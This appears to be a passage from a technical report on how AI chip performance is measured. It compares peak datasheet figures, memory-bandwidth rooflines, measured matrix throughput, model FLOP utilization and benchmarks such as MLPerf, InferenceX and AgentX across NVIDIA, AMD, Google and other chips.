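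Training easily exceeds this threshold. If each chip processes 16,384 tokens at once through a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the intensity is about 3,280 operations per byte, 11 times the H100's threshold. The arithmetic takes 2.2 milliseconds at peak, and the memory traffic takes 0.2 milliseconds. Smaller layers exceed the threshold by less. The layer from NVIDIA's guide, with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a batch of 512 examples, has an intensity of 315 operations per byte, which is more than twice the V100's threshold but barely above the H100's.

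Generating text for a single user falls far below the threshold. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads every weight and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. At 2 bytes per weight, that is one operation per byte. At that rate, an H100 can do only 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.34% of its peak.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates tokens per second by dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the weights in bytes. For a 30-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, the H100 has to read 60 gigabytes per token, which takes 18 milliseconds and gives 56 tokens per second. The arithmetic would take 0.06 milliseconds. An H200, which has the same peak arithmetic rate but more bandwidth, could generate 80 tokens per second.

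Shorter number formats save time in both examples. In the training example, 8-bit numbers halve the time because they double the chip's peak rate. In the generation example, 8-bit weights halve the time per token because the chip has to read only 30 gigabytes for each one, which raises the rate to 112 tokens per second. A chip with faster FP4 circuits but the same memory would not generate text for one user any faster.

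Operators can raise the intensity by serving many users together, since the chip then reads each weight once for all of them. But the stored values that attention uses differ for each user. How To Scale Your Model analyzes a similar multiplication, in which every example has its own matrix, and finds an intensity of about 2 in 8-bit formats at any batch size. Large batches therefore fix only part of the problem, especially with long texts.

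The roofline gives an upper limit on speed. It assumes that the chip loads the next data while it processes the current data. If the chip can't do both at once, the loading and processing times add up, which at worst doubles the total time.

### How far memory bandwidth lags

Arithmetic throughput has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that from 2007 to 2025, the FP16 peak of each year's top NVIDIA GPU grew by 68.7% a year, while its memory bandwidth grew by 29.6%. The ratio of peak throughput to bandwidth therefore grew by 30.2% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Across all of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, the ratio grew by 32.5% a year.

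Part of that growth comes from the switch to shorter number formats. The series begins with FP32 rates, and an FP32 number takes up twice as many bytes as an FP16 one. Switching to FP16 can therefore double a GPU's operations per byte without a larger batch. Over 18 years, that doubling accounts for about four percentage points of growth a year.

The same trend has been slower in Google's chips. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), peak BF16 throughput per TPU rose about 50-fold between 2017 and 2025, while memory bandwidth rose about tenfold. The ratio of throughput to bandwidth grew about 22% a year.

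The next table gives the 16-bit threshold for individual chips. Its last column shows the share of peak that each chip could reach at one operation per byte, as when generating text for one user.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Threshold (FLOP per byte) | Share of peak at 1 FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 21 | 0.73 | 29 | 3.5% |
| V100 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 | 0.72% |
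| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 0.64% |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 0.34% |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 0.49% |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 0.36% |
| TPU v6e | 910 | 1.6 | 569 | 0.18% |

Most of the increase came in two jumps. The first tensor cores raised the threshold almost fivefold between the P100 and the V100, and the H100 later nearly doubled it. The B200's threshold is slightly lower than the H100's, so growth of 30% a year fits the whole period better than it fits the last few years.

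Shorter formats usually leave the required batch size unchanged, because the peak doubles when the bytes per number halve. On the B300, however, the FP4 peak is six times the 16-bit peak, while 4-bit numbers take up a quarter of the bytes, so the chip needs a batch 1.5 times as large in FP4 as in BF16.

### Measured matrix throughput

A large matrix product runs below the peak even though memory bandwidth doesn't limit it. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) lists several reasons: data has to move between levels of memory inside the chip, each operation takes time to set up and finish, and hot chips often run below the boost clock on the datasheet.

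The result also depends on the test. *Posts by Evan Masters*, on AMD's developer blog, distinguishes two measured rates. The maximum achievable rate is the highest sustained throughput over a range of matrix sizes. The typical attained rate is an average over a set of sizes chosen before the test. The maximum is closer to a hardware limit, but it favors the chip because the tester picks the best size after seeing the results.

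In 2018, Markidis and colleagues got 83 trillion FLOP/s out of the V100's tensor cores, two-thirds of the peak, using early versions of NVIDIA's software. For the H100, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, takes 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of the peak, as the achievable maximum. *How To Scale Your Model* says the H100 and B200 usually reach 80–85% of their peaks, and TPUs close to 95%.

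Testers don't always compare a chip's measured throughput with the same peak figure. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that the B200's tensor cores reach 96–99% of a theoretical peak calculated from a clock rate. The paper's FP8 and FP4 results are both 86% of the peaks in NVIDIA's specifications.

#### Clock speed and power

Much of the shortfall comes from lower clock speeds. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a stress test that pushed B300s against their power limit with very large matrix products. The median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput from 1,366 trillion to 1,163 trillion FLOP/s. Throughput per megahertz hardly changed, at 1.16 trillion to 1.19 trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, the chip would need to run at about 1,900 MHz to reach its 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

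AMD's MI355X also falls short of its peak figure. In tests for *ZYFA* (2026), a paper on attention software, the chip's matrix circuits did as many operations per cycle as the datasheet lists, but the clock stayed below the 2.4 GHz used for the datasheet's peak. The chip stayed under its power cap throughout, and AMD's monitoring tool indicated a limit on electric current instead. The clock also ran slower when the numbers changed more from one instruction to the next, so a test that multiplies matrices full of zeros could overstate what the chip does with real data.

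The clock can also fall further at higher precision. *ZYFA* measured 1.99 quadrillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 4.60 quadrillion in FP8, a ratio of 2.3 instead of the usual 2. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) found a larger effect, caused by the power limit, on a chip from Tenstorrent, a smaller manufacturer. With all 64 cores working at full precision, which takes more energy per operation, the clock fell to 57% of its nominal speed. In a faster, lower-precision mode, it only fell to 86%.

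#### Software

The effect of software is clearest on AMD's chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the MI300X reached about 620 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 in independent tests, less than half of its 1,307 trillion peak. This made it slower than the H100, despite its higher peak, and the paper attributes the result to AMD's immature libraries. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) of SemiAnalysis tested the MI300X against NVIDIA's H100 and H200 for five months and also concluded that the MI300X's specifications don't represent its real performance.

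*Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) separates the software's share of the loss from the hardware's. With matrix instructions issued directly, the MI300A reached 769 to 822 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, about 80% of its 980 trillion peak. Through AMD's standard library, it reached 565 trillion. The hardware therefore accounts for a loss of about 20% of the peak, and the library for roughly as much again.

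The choice of library matters on NVIDIA's chips too. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) tested matrix products on the B200 and B300 and got at least half of the datasheet peak in every format except FP4 on the B300, which reached less than a third. The FP4 tests used NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. The same chip reached 48–52% of its FP4 peak with cuBLASLt, another NVIDIA library.

The table compares these measurements with dense datasheet peaks, both in trillions of operations per second. The MI355X peaks are estimates. The FP16 figure is based on Del Sozzo and colleagues' finding that the chip's FP16 peak is 1.12 times the B300's, and the FP8 figure is double the FP16 figure.

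| Chip and format | Measured | Peak | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, FP16 | 83 | 125 | 66% | Markidis and colleagues |
| H100, BF16 | 795 | 989 | 80% | *Deep Ignorance* |
| B200, FP8 | 3,851 | 4,500 | 86% | *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* |
| B200, FP4 | 7,700 | 9,000 | 86% | *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* |
| MI300X, BF16 | 620 | 1,307 | 47% | *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* |
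| MI300A, FP16, library | 565 | 980 | 58% | *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* |
| MI300A, FP8, library | 1,080 | 1,961 | 55% | *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* |
| MI355X, BF16 | 1,990 | 2,520 | 79% | *ZYFA* |
| MI355X, FP8 | 4,600 | 5,040 | 91% | *ZYFA* |

The MI355X figures were measured with loops of bare matrix instructions, so they exclude losses in the library. The comparable figure for the MI300A is therefore 80%, not the 58% that includes those losses.

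A model's shape can also lower the rate. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of GPT-OSS-120B, whose attention works on vectors of 64 numbers. The matrix units in Google's recent TPUs are 256 × 256 grids, so each vector fills a quarter of the width and the chip pads the rest with zeros. The arithmetic is right, though Google has an interest in explaining away a poor result on its own chips. The 95% figure for TPUs therefore depends on matrices that fill the grid.

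### Model FLOP utilization

Training involves more than matrix products, so the usual measure for a whole run is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak throughput that goes into arithmetic the model requires:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

The factor of 6 comes from the three matrix products each layer needs in a training step. Each product takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the parameters used are counted.

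Suppose 1,000 H100s take 12 days to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Training requires 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. In 12 days, or 1.04 million seconds, the chips could have done 1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 1.04 × 10⁶ = 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP at their peak rate, so the MFU is 41%.

That is a typical value for a well-run job. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on H100s in 2024. Later results vary more widely:

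| Training run | Chip | MFU | Delivered per chip (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 56% | 558 |
| Hu, 8 billion parameters, BF16 | GB200 | 44% | 1,089 |
| Beam | B300 | 21% | 473 |

The figure for Beam, a language model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The figure for *Deep Ignorance* is based on the throughput that the training software logged on 128 H100s, so it may include some operations that a strict MFU calculation excludes.

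MFU already accounts for a chip falling short of its peak in matrix multiplication, so an analyst shouldn't apply both corrections. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the 558 trillion FLOP/s in its own run is 70% of the 794.5 trillion an H100 can achieve in matrix multiplication, which is 80% of the chip's peak.

#### What goes into the numerator

Two groups can report different MFUs for the same run, for example if only one counts the two large matrix products in attention. The factor of 6 misses these products because they don't depend on the number of parameters. Beam's developers left them out, which made little difference because they were only about 2% of the total. Hu included them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which Hu trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, they account for 12.9 billion of the 57.9 billion FLOP per token. Without them, the MFU would fall from 44% to 34%.

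To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. MFU excludes this recomputation because the model doesn't require it, so a measure that counts every operation the chip performs would be higher for the same run.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a collection of performance records from AI systems, calculates MFU differently for GPUs and TPUs. For GPUs it divides the operations by the length of the whole training step, but for TPUs it divides by only the time the chip spent running operations that count toward the total. This may leave out time that a TPU spends waiting for other chips. *CCL-Bench* reports a higher MFU on Google's TPU v6e than on the A100 in all five workloads it compares, with 36.3% against 16.9% in one case. The gap is large enough that TPUs may still have the higher MFU, but its size is unreliable.

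#### Which peak goes into the denominator

The choice of peak matters even more for low-precision training. Hu divides by the GB200's BF16 peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for every run, including those in FP4. The BF16 run then scores 44%, the standard NVFP4 run 64% and the run with custom MXFP4 software 88%. Measured against the chip's FP4 peak of 10,000 trillion FLOP/s, the two FP4 runs score 16% and 22%.

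Dividing achieved throughput by the BF16 peak shows how much training the chip gets done, while dividing it by the FP4 peak shows how much of the advertised speed the developer gets. Hu describes the BF16 result as effective throughput, not as the share of FP4 circuits in use. Readers can't draw either conclusion from an MFU reported without its peak and number format.

### Where the rest of the time goes

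If matrix products can reach 80% of an H100's peak and training reaches 40%, training loses half of the achievable rate. Some of the loss comes from operations other than matrix products. In *ForgeTrain*'s profile of a small model, element-by-element operations alone took 24% of the GPU's computing time.

Large models also lose time to communication, because they are spread over many chips that must exchange results. The roofline model covers this too, with link speed in place of memory bandwidth. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, two TPUs each multiply half of a matrix pair, then send each other their partial sums. Each can do 197 trillion FLOP/s but send only 45 billion bytes per second, so the inputs must be more than 8,755 numbers wide before arithmetic takes longer than communication. At a width of 4,096, sending the sums would take about twice as long as calculating them.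 Software can hide some of this time by sending one result while calculating the next.

Failures and restarts also slow training. Beam's MFU was 21% in steady operation but averaged 18% when its developers included the slow steps after each restart. An analyst needs the lower, averaged figure to estimate how long a run will take. Google Cloud uses "goodput" for the rate of computation that advances the training, excluding faults, stalls and recoveries.

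### Whether the shortfall cancels out of a growth rate

Analysts who fit trends to peak figures know that chips don't reach them. Their main defense is that growth rates don't change if every chip falls short by the same percentage. If every chip delivers 40% of its peak, a chip with twice the peak delivers twice as much. Del Sozzo and colleagues add the practical reason that peak figures exist for every GPU since 2007 and are comparable over time, whereas no benchmark covers the whole period. They acknowledge that peak figures assume a boost clock that a GPU can hold only briefly.

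The argument works for growth but not for totals. Someone who adds up a company's chips at their peak rates overstates its usable computing power by the same factor every year. For growth, the relevant equation is

growth in delivered rate = growth in peak × growth in utilization

with each term as a yearly factor. If utilization halved in five years, from 40% to 20%, its yearly factor would be 0.87. A peak growing 68.7% a year would then correspond to delivered growth of 47%. Utilization has to change a lot to overturn a trend this steep, but it can easily shift the rate by several percentage points.

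#### Evidence from training runs

Epoch AI's analysis of what drove the growth in training compute provides the most direct test. Among 22 models with utilization estimates, utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.2. Epoch AI left this trend out of the main analysis because both the trend and the sample were small. Including it would raise the growth in the speed of the hardware used for training from 41% to 55% a year. But the interval is consistent with no change, and developers may be more willing to publish utilization when it is high.

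Beam reached 21% of peak on B300s, about half of what Meta got from H100s two years earlier. Each B300 delivered only 11–26% more operations per second than one of Meta's H100s, although its peak is 2.3 times as high. The kind of model probably explains much of the gap. Meta's model, Llama 3.1 405B, uses all its parameters for every token, while Beam uses only some. Google Cloud notes that such sparse models make it harder to use a chip's arithmetic fully and put more load on the network. Hu's 8-billion-parameter model, which also uses all its parameters for every token, reached 44% on a GB200, so Blackwell chips can reach the percentage Meta got, though Hu's job was much smaller and had less communication to slow it down.

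#### Evidence from matrix products

Matrix tests remove the differences between models. Over the five years from the V100 to the H100, the 16-bit peak rose 7.9-fold (51% a year) and the best measured rate rose 9.6-fold (57% a year). The true difference between these growth rates is probably smaller, because the V100 test used the chip's first software and later versions may have done better.

Masters states that the gap between peak and achievable rates has widened on modern AI chips, so peak trends would overstate growth in achievable rates. The B300's results under its power limit fit this view, but the H100 and B200 both achieve 80–85% of peak, which suggests no decline between those two generations. For 16-bit matrix products on NVIDIA's chips, the achievable share of peak appears to change by at most a few percent a year in either direction, which is small next to growth of 50–70%.

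#### Where the defense fails

The shortfall varies by number format. In theory, FP8 doubles the speed of BF16, but *LLMQ* (2025), which presents training software for consumer GPUs, measured a gain of about 50% on sufficiently large models. The software therefore achieved about three-quarters as large a share of peak speed in FP8 as in BF16. Hu's standard FP4 run used 16% of its peak, against 44% for BF16. A trend that switches to each new chip's shortest format therefore overstates growth in delivered training speed, even before accounting for lower accuracy. Tracking a single format avoids this bias.

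The shortfall has also grown for work limited by memory bandwidth. At one operation per byte, the share of the peak that a chip could use fell from 3.5% on the P100 to 0.36% on the B200. The B200's 16-bit peak is 106 times the P100's, but it could generate text for one user only 11 times as fast. Bandwidth is a better guide than peak throughput to a chip's speed on such work. At the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for top GPUs, peak FP16 throughput increases 14-fold in five years, while bandwidth increases 3.7-fold.

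## Measuring hardware by the work it completes

An analyst can time a chip on a real job instead of correcting its peak figure for everything that slows it down. The measured time already reflects memory bandwidth, links between chips, clock speed and software. But it applies only to that job and the software in use at the time, so the choice of task matters as much as the choice of unit does for peak figures.

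### What MLPerf holds fixed

The best-known tests of this kind are MLPerf Training and MLPerf Inference, which the industry consortium MLCommons publishes in regular rounds. Manufacturers and cloud companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results.

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. In the closed division, which is meant for comparing hardware, the rules fix the model, the data and the quality target. Entrants choose the chips, how many to use, the software, the number format and some training settings, such as the batch size. The open division allows other models and methods.

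The quality target removes the need for a conversion factor between number formats. Suppose FP4 makes each training step 1.5 times as fast as BF16, but the model needs 20% more steps to reach the target. The measured speedup is then 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. But MLPerf runs are far shorter than a developer's full training run, so they can miss accuracy problems that appear late, as FP4's often do. Doubling the number of chips also rarely halves the training time, because the chips spend a larger share of it exchanging results, so a fair comparison needs systems of similar size.

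MLPerf Inference fixes a trained model, a set of inputs and a minimum accuracy, typically 99% or 99.9% of the original model's. Entrants can convert the weights to a shorter number format but can't retrain the model. An FP4 operation therefore counts in full as long as the model meets the minimum accuracy. In the offline test, all the inputs are available at once and the score is total throughput. In the server test, requests arrive at random times and the score is the highest request rate the system can handle within set time limits.

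### Two generations on MLPerf Inference

The GB300 reached up to 1.4 times the throughput of the GB200 on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a year later, a system with 72 Vera Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300. The table compares these gains with those in dense peak throughput per GPU, assuming the systems in each comparison were the same size.

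| Comparison | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | FP4 peak | MLPerf Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 ÷ GB200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | up to 1.4 |
| Vera Rubin ÷ GB300 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.95 |

Across both comparisons, peak FP4 throughput is the best guide to the MLPerf gains, which are 7% and 16% smaller than the gains in that peak. The 8-bit peak, on which H100-equivalents are based, reflects none of the first gain and overstates the second by 80%.

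The result for Vera Rubin may be too low. Version 6.1 was the chip's first round of MLPerf Inference (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*), and software for a new chip usually improves. NVIDIA's software changes alone had raised its results by up to 1.6 times since the previous round.

### Throughput against speed per user

Serving many users at once raises a chip's total output but slows each user's text. Results from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that MLCommons launched in November 2026, show how large the effect is. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives these figures for Vera Rubin NVL72 systems:

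| Simultaneous requests | Output tokens per second, total | Tokens per second per user | First token within (90% of requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 seconds |

Total output is 61 times as high at the heavier load, but each user gets text at a fifth of the speed and may wait nine seconds for it to start. A programmer waiting for an answer would prefer the lighter load, while a company summarizing a million documents overnight would prefer the heavier one.

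SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, built its InferenceX benchmark around this trade-off. It launched the benchmark as InferenceMAX and had renamed it by the time of *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). For each combination of chip, model and software, InferenceX plots tokens per second per chip against tokens per second per user at several loads. Comparing two chips therefore means comparing two curves, and the ratio of their throughput per chip can change with the speed each user gets.

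InferenceX also reports the cost of a million tokens:

cost per million tokens = (hourly cost × 10⁶) ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

At a given hourly cost, a token from the Vera Rubin system costs 61 times as much at the lighter load as at the heavier one. A price per token is therefore of little use without the speed per user at which it was measured.

Speed per user can be measured in two ways. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* defines interactivity as the rate at which tokens arrive once the answer has started. The second measure divides the number of tokens in the answer by the total time from request to finish. If a user waits 2 seconds and then receives 200 tokens at 100 per second, the interactivity is 100 tokens per second, but the second measure is 200 ÷ (2 + 2) = 50 tokens per second. The difference is largest for short answers.

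Another way to combine speed and output is goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every time limit. Google Cloud uses the same word for useful progress in training. Nexithon Technologies points out that throughput can keep rising with load while goodput falls, because the system accepts more requests than it can finish in time. If the first token had to arrive within half a second, most of the requests in the 1,536-request test would probably not count toward goodput.

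### AgentX and coding agents

InferenceX originally used requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a test based on coding agents, because long, many-step agent tasks had come to dominate commercial inference. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so servers save the attention values they have already calculated and reuse them. In AgentX, more than 95% of the input can come from these saved values. For a step with 100,000 tokens of history, the chip might process only 5,000 of them, but it needs enough memory to keep the values for the rest.

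AgentX is a benchmark based on sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, agreed to share. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published records omit the text and code but keep the lengths, timing, reuse of earlier input and branches where an agent starts helper agents. The benchmark replays these sessions with made-up text.

Several rules keep the results comparable. The server must generate the recorded number of tokens, even if the model would have stopped sooner. Pauses between steps match the recording, but periods when every session is idle are capped at 10 seconds. Each conversation starts with a unique marker, so a server can't score well by reusing values from another session. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes.

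InferenceX stores quality tests with its results, but a number format that makes a model's answers worse doesn't lower its speed score. The same format could fail the accuracy test in MLPerf Inference.

### A thirtyfold gain from a chip with twice the peak

NVIDIA reports up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt from Vera Rubin as from the GB300 on AgentX. NVIDIA made the measurement itself, using one model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 160 tokens per second per user (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). The same generation gained a factor of 2.3 in peak FP4 throughput and 1.95 on MLPerf Inference.

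The chosen speed probably explains much of the difference. Every system has a maximum speed per user, and its throughput falls sharply as it approaches that maximum. Suppose an old system produces 1,000 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second, but only 20 when each user gets 160. If a new system produces 2,000 at the lower speed and 600 at the higher one, its throughput is twice as high in the first case and 30 times as high in the second. Choosing a speed close enough to the old system's maximum can make the ratio arbitrarily large. The 30-fold gain is real for a customer who needs 160 tokens per second, but it would be a poor estimate of progress for anyone else.

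The ratio also depends heavily on the model. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The likely reason is memory capacity. At 4.5 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's weights take up 900 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of an eight-GPU H200 server. Kimi's take up 1,575 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across servers, and data moves more slowly between servers than between GPUs in the same server.

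Amazon's Trainium3 chip beat NVIDIA's GB300 by 4% on the AgentX benchmark, running a 744-billion-parameter model in FP4. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026), Trainium3 also delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, although the GB300 system produced its first token sooner. If both ratios come from the same load, the GB300 must cost about 2.2 times as much to run, so nearly all of Trainium3's advantage per dollar comes from its lower price.

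### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

A benchmark covers only chips that someone has tested. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index models how much agent work each chip could serve and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents, so a chip that can serve half as much as a GB300 counts as 0.5.

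Nexithon Technologies quotes the index as giving a GB300 about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 and about 1.9 times that of a B300 in an eight-GPU HGX server. The table converts these ratios to GB300-equivalents and compares them with peak 8-bit throughput.

| Chip | Inference Performance Index | 8-bit peak relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, in groups of 72 | 1 | 1 |
| B300, in groups of 8 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
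| H100 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The GB300 and B300 use the same silicon. Most of the difference between them comes from the links, which let 72 GPUs work closely together in a GB300 system and eight in a B300 system.

The GB300's 25-fold lead over the H100 is harder to explain, because no single specification improved that much. The GB300 has 2.5 times the peak 8-bit throughput, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 3.5 times the memory. However, the model takes up part of a server's memory, so a moderate increase in total memory can greatly increase the space left for serving users.

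A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4.5 bits each takes up about 563 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, which leaves about 10 per GPU for users' saved values. Eight B300s leave about 198 per GPU. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,000 gigabytes and has to store the model only once, which leaves 270 per GPU, 28 times as much as on the H100s. This ratio is close to Li's 25 partly by luck. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 4, so a single inference ratio can't hold for models of every size.

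Measured results give some support to a lead of this size. The GB300 had a 20-fold lead over the H100's generation on AA-AgentPerf, another agent benchmark, according to *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026). The workloads differ, so this is only a rough check, but it makes a ratio of 2.5 look much too low for agents.

#### Why inference capacity grew faster than compute

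*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of 8-bit compute therefore became 4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

A change in the mix of chips can produce a gap of this size. A GB300 does 25 times as much agent work as an H100 by the index, with 2.5 times the 8-bit compute, so it does 10 times as much work per unit of compute. Suppose the world had only these two chips, and the GB300's share of total compute rose from 30% to 62% in a year. If the H100's work per unit of compute is set to 1, the average would rise from 0.7 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 to 0.38 + 0.62 × 10 = 6.6, or about 1.8-fold. Multiplying that by 2.6-fold growth in compute gives roughly the 4.6-fold growth Li found.

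Nexithon Technologies also credits better serving software. But if the index gives each type of chip one fixed score, software can't contribute to the 4.6, and real capacity grew even faster. The gap should shrink as older chips become a small part of the total. Once nearly all chips are GB300s or similar, adding more raises both measures at the same rate, until a new generation changes the balance between memory and arithmetic again.

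### The case for modeling each design separately

Some researchers in AI governance reject any single scale for all chips. They argue that peak operations and memory bandwidth were good measures when almost all AI chips were GPUs or similar designs, but that newer designs have different bottlenecks and even different basic operations. They would model each design separately, recording what limits it in architecture, manufacturing and deployment, and estimating what would happen if engineers removed those limits. For example, Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, and its growth depends partly on how many TSMC can manufacture.

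The main example is the chip designed by Groq, which NVIDIA absorbed in a $20 billion deal, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. GPUs keep a model's weights in separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Groq's chip has no high-bandwidth memory. It keeps the weights in memory on the chip itself and reads them at 150 terabytes per second, about 19 times the B200's rate. A chart of high-bandwidth memory would therefore show zero for one of the fastest chips for generating text.

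#### Testing the Groq example

The example shows that high-bandwidth memory is the wrong thing to count for Groq's chip, but the roofline model still works with the speed of whichever memory holds the weights. A 30-billion-parameter model in 16 bits has 60 gigabytes of weights. A B200 reads them in 7.5 milliseconds, so it can generate 133 tokens per second for one user. At 150 terabytes per second, reading them takes 0.4 milliseconds, which allows 2,500 tokens per second.

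Groq's chip holds only about half a gigabyte, so the model needs at least 120 chips, each storing one part of the model and passing its results to the next. A single user still gets up to 2,500 tokens per second, before accounting for transfer time, but only one chip is working at any moment.

With 120 users, all 120 chips can be busy, and each accounts for an average of 2,500 tokens per second. One B200 serving the same 120 users could produce 16,000 tokens per second if reading weights is the only limit. Groq's design is then 19 times as fast for each user, while the B200 produces 6.4 times as much per chip. InferenceX's two axes show this trade-off on the same scales for both designs. The chips may differ in price, so determining which is the better buy would require comparing cost per token.

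FuriosaAI's chip is a second, weaker example. It computes tensor contractions, which extend matrix multiplication to arrays with more than two dimensions. A contraction still consists of multiplications and additions, and their number is twice the product of the sizes of all the dimensions involved. Supporters of separate models say that one FLOP on this chip does more than one on a GPU. The chip may move less data per operation, which would raise its arithmetic intensity and therefore the share of its peak performance it can reach, but the operations themselves would be the same.

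#### Systems that combine designs

Using a separate model for each design is also difficult when one job runs on two designs, because the analyst needs a rule for dividing the credit between them. A task benchmark can time the whole system. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a system in which GB300s process the input and Cerebras chips generate the output. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that the companies gave no benchmarks.

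Separate models are more useful for forecasting. A benchmark measures how fast Groq's chip is now, but not how quickly on-chip memory will get denser or cheaper. However, newer designs have been through only a few generations, too few for a reliable growth rate. The researchers who propose separate models expect GPUs to remain dominant until about 2028, so a GPU trend should be good enough for forecasts up to then.

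### Why benchmarks can't replace peak figures

Benchmarks mix hardware gains with software gains. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimized software tripled the peak throughput of B200s on AgentX compared with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. This was enough to beat every comparable published result for the newer GB300. Storage can matter as much. WEKA, which sells storage systems, and the cloud company Nebius added a shared store for previously calculated values to a server with eight B300s. According to Nexithon Technologies, output per GPU-hour rose 3.7-fold because the GPUs no longer had to recalculate those values. doubleAI, WEKA and Nebius all have a commercial interest in these results, but the gains are larger than many differences between chip generations.

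Comparing chips in the same round reduces the effect of software improvements on the result. Vera Rubin's result was 1.95 times the GB300's in the same round. If the GB300's software had improved by the full factor of 1.6 since the previous round, comparing Vera Rubin with the older GB300 result would have given 1.95 × 1.6 = 3.1. A same-round comparison still favors the older chip, because programmers have had longer to tune software for it.

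Benchmark tasks also change. MLPerf Inference v6.1 added tests of small agents and of models that look up documents before answering, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). New tasks keep a benchmark relevant, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Analysts can link the two sets of results through a chip that has run both tests, but the performance ratio between chips may differ from task to task. Current tasks also tend to favor current chips, because engineers designed them with such work in mind. The H100 may have a twenty-fifth of the GB300's capacity for running agents, but it would compare much better on the short chats and smaller models of 2023.

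Manufacturers also tune for the tests. SemiAnalysis complains that entrants to other benchmarks often submit software built only for the test. InferenceX makes this harder by publishing its code and rerunning tests when the software changes. Its partners have still made more than 50 changes to serving software targeting AgentX. These changes went into programs that anyone can use, so they also speed up real agents, though mostly those that resemble the recorded sessions. NVIDIA also maintains the tool that runs AgentX. The tool's code is public, which limits the risk of bias, but NVIDIA's rivals have reason to check it.

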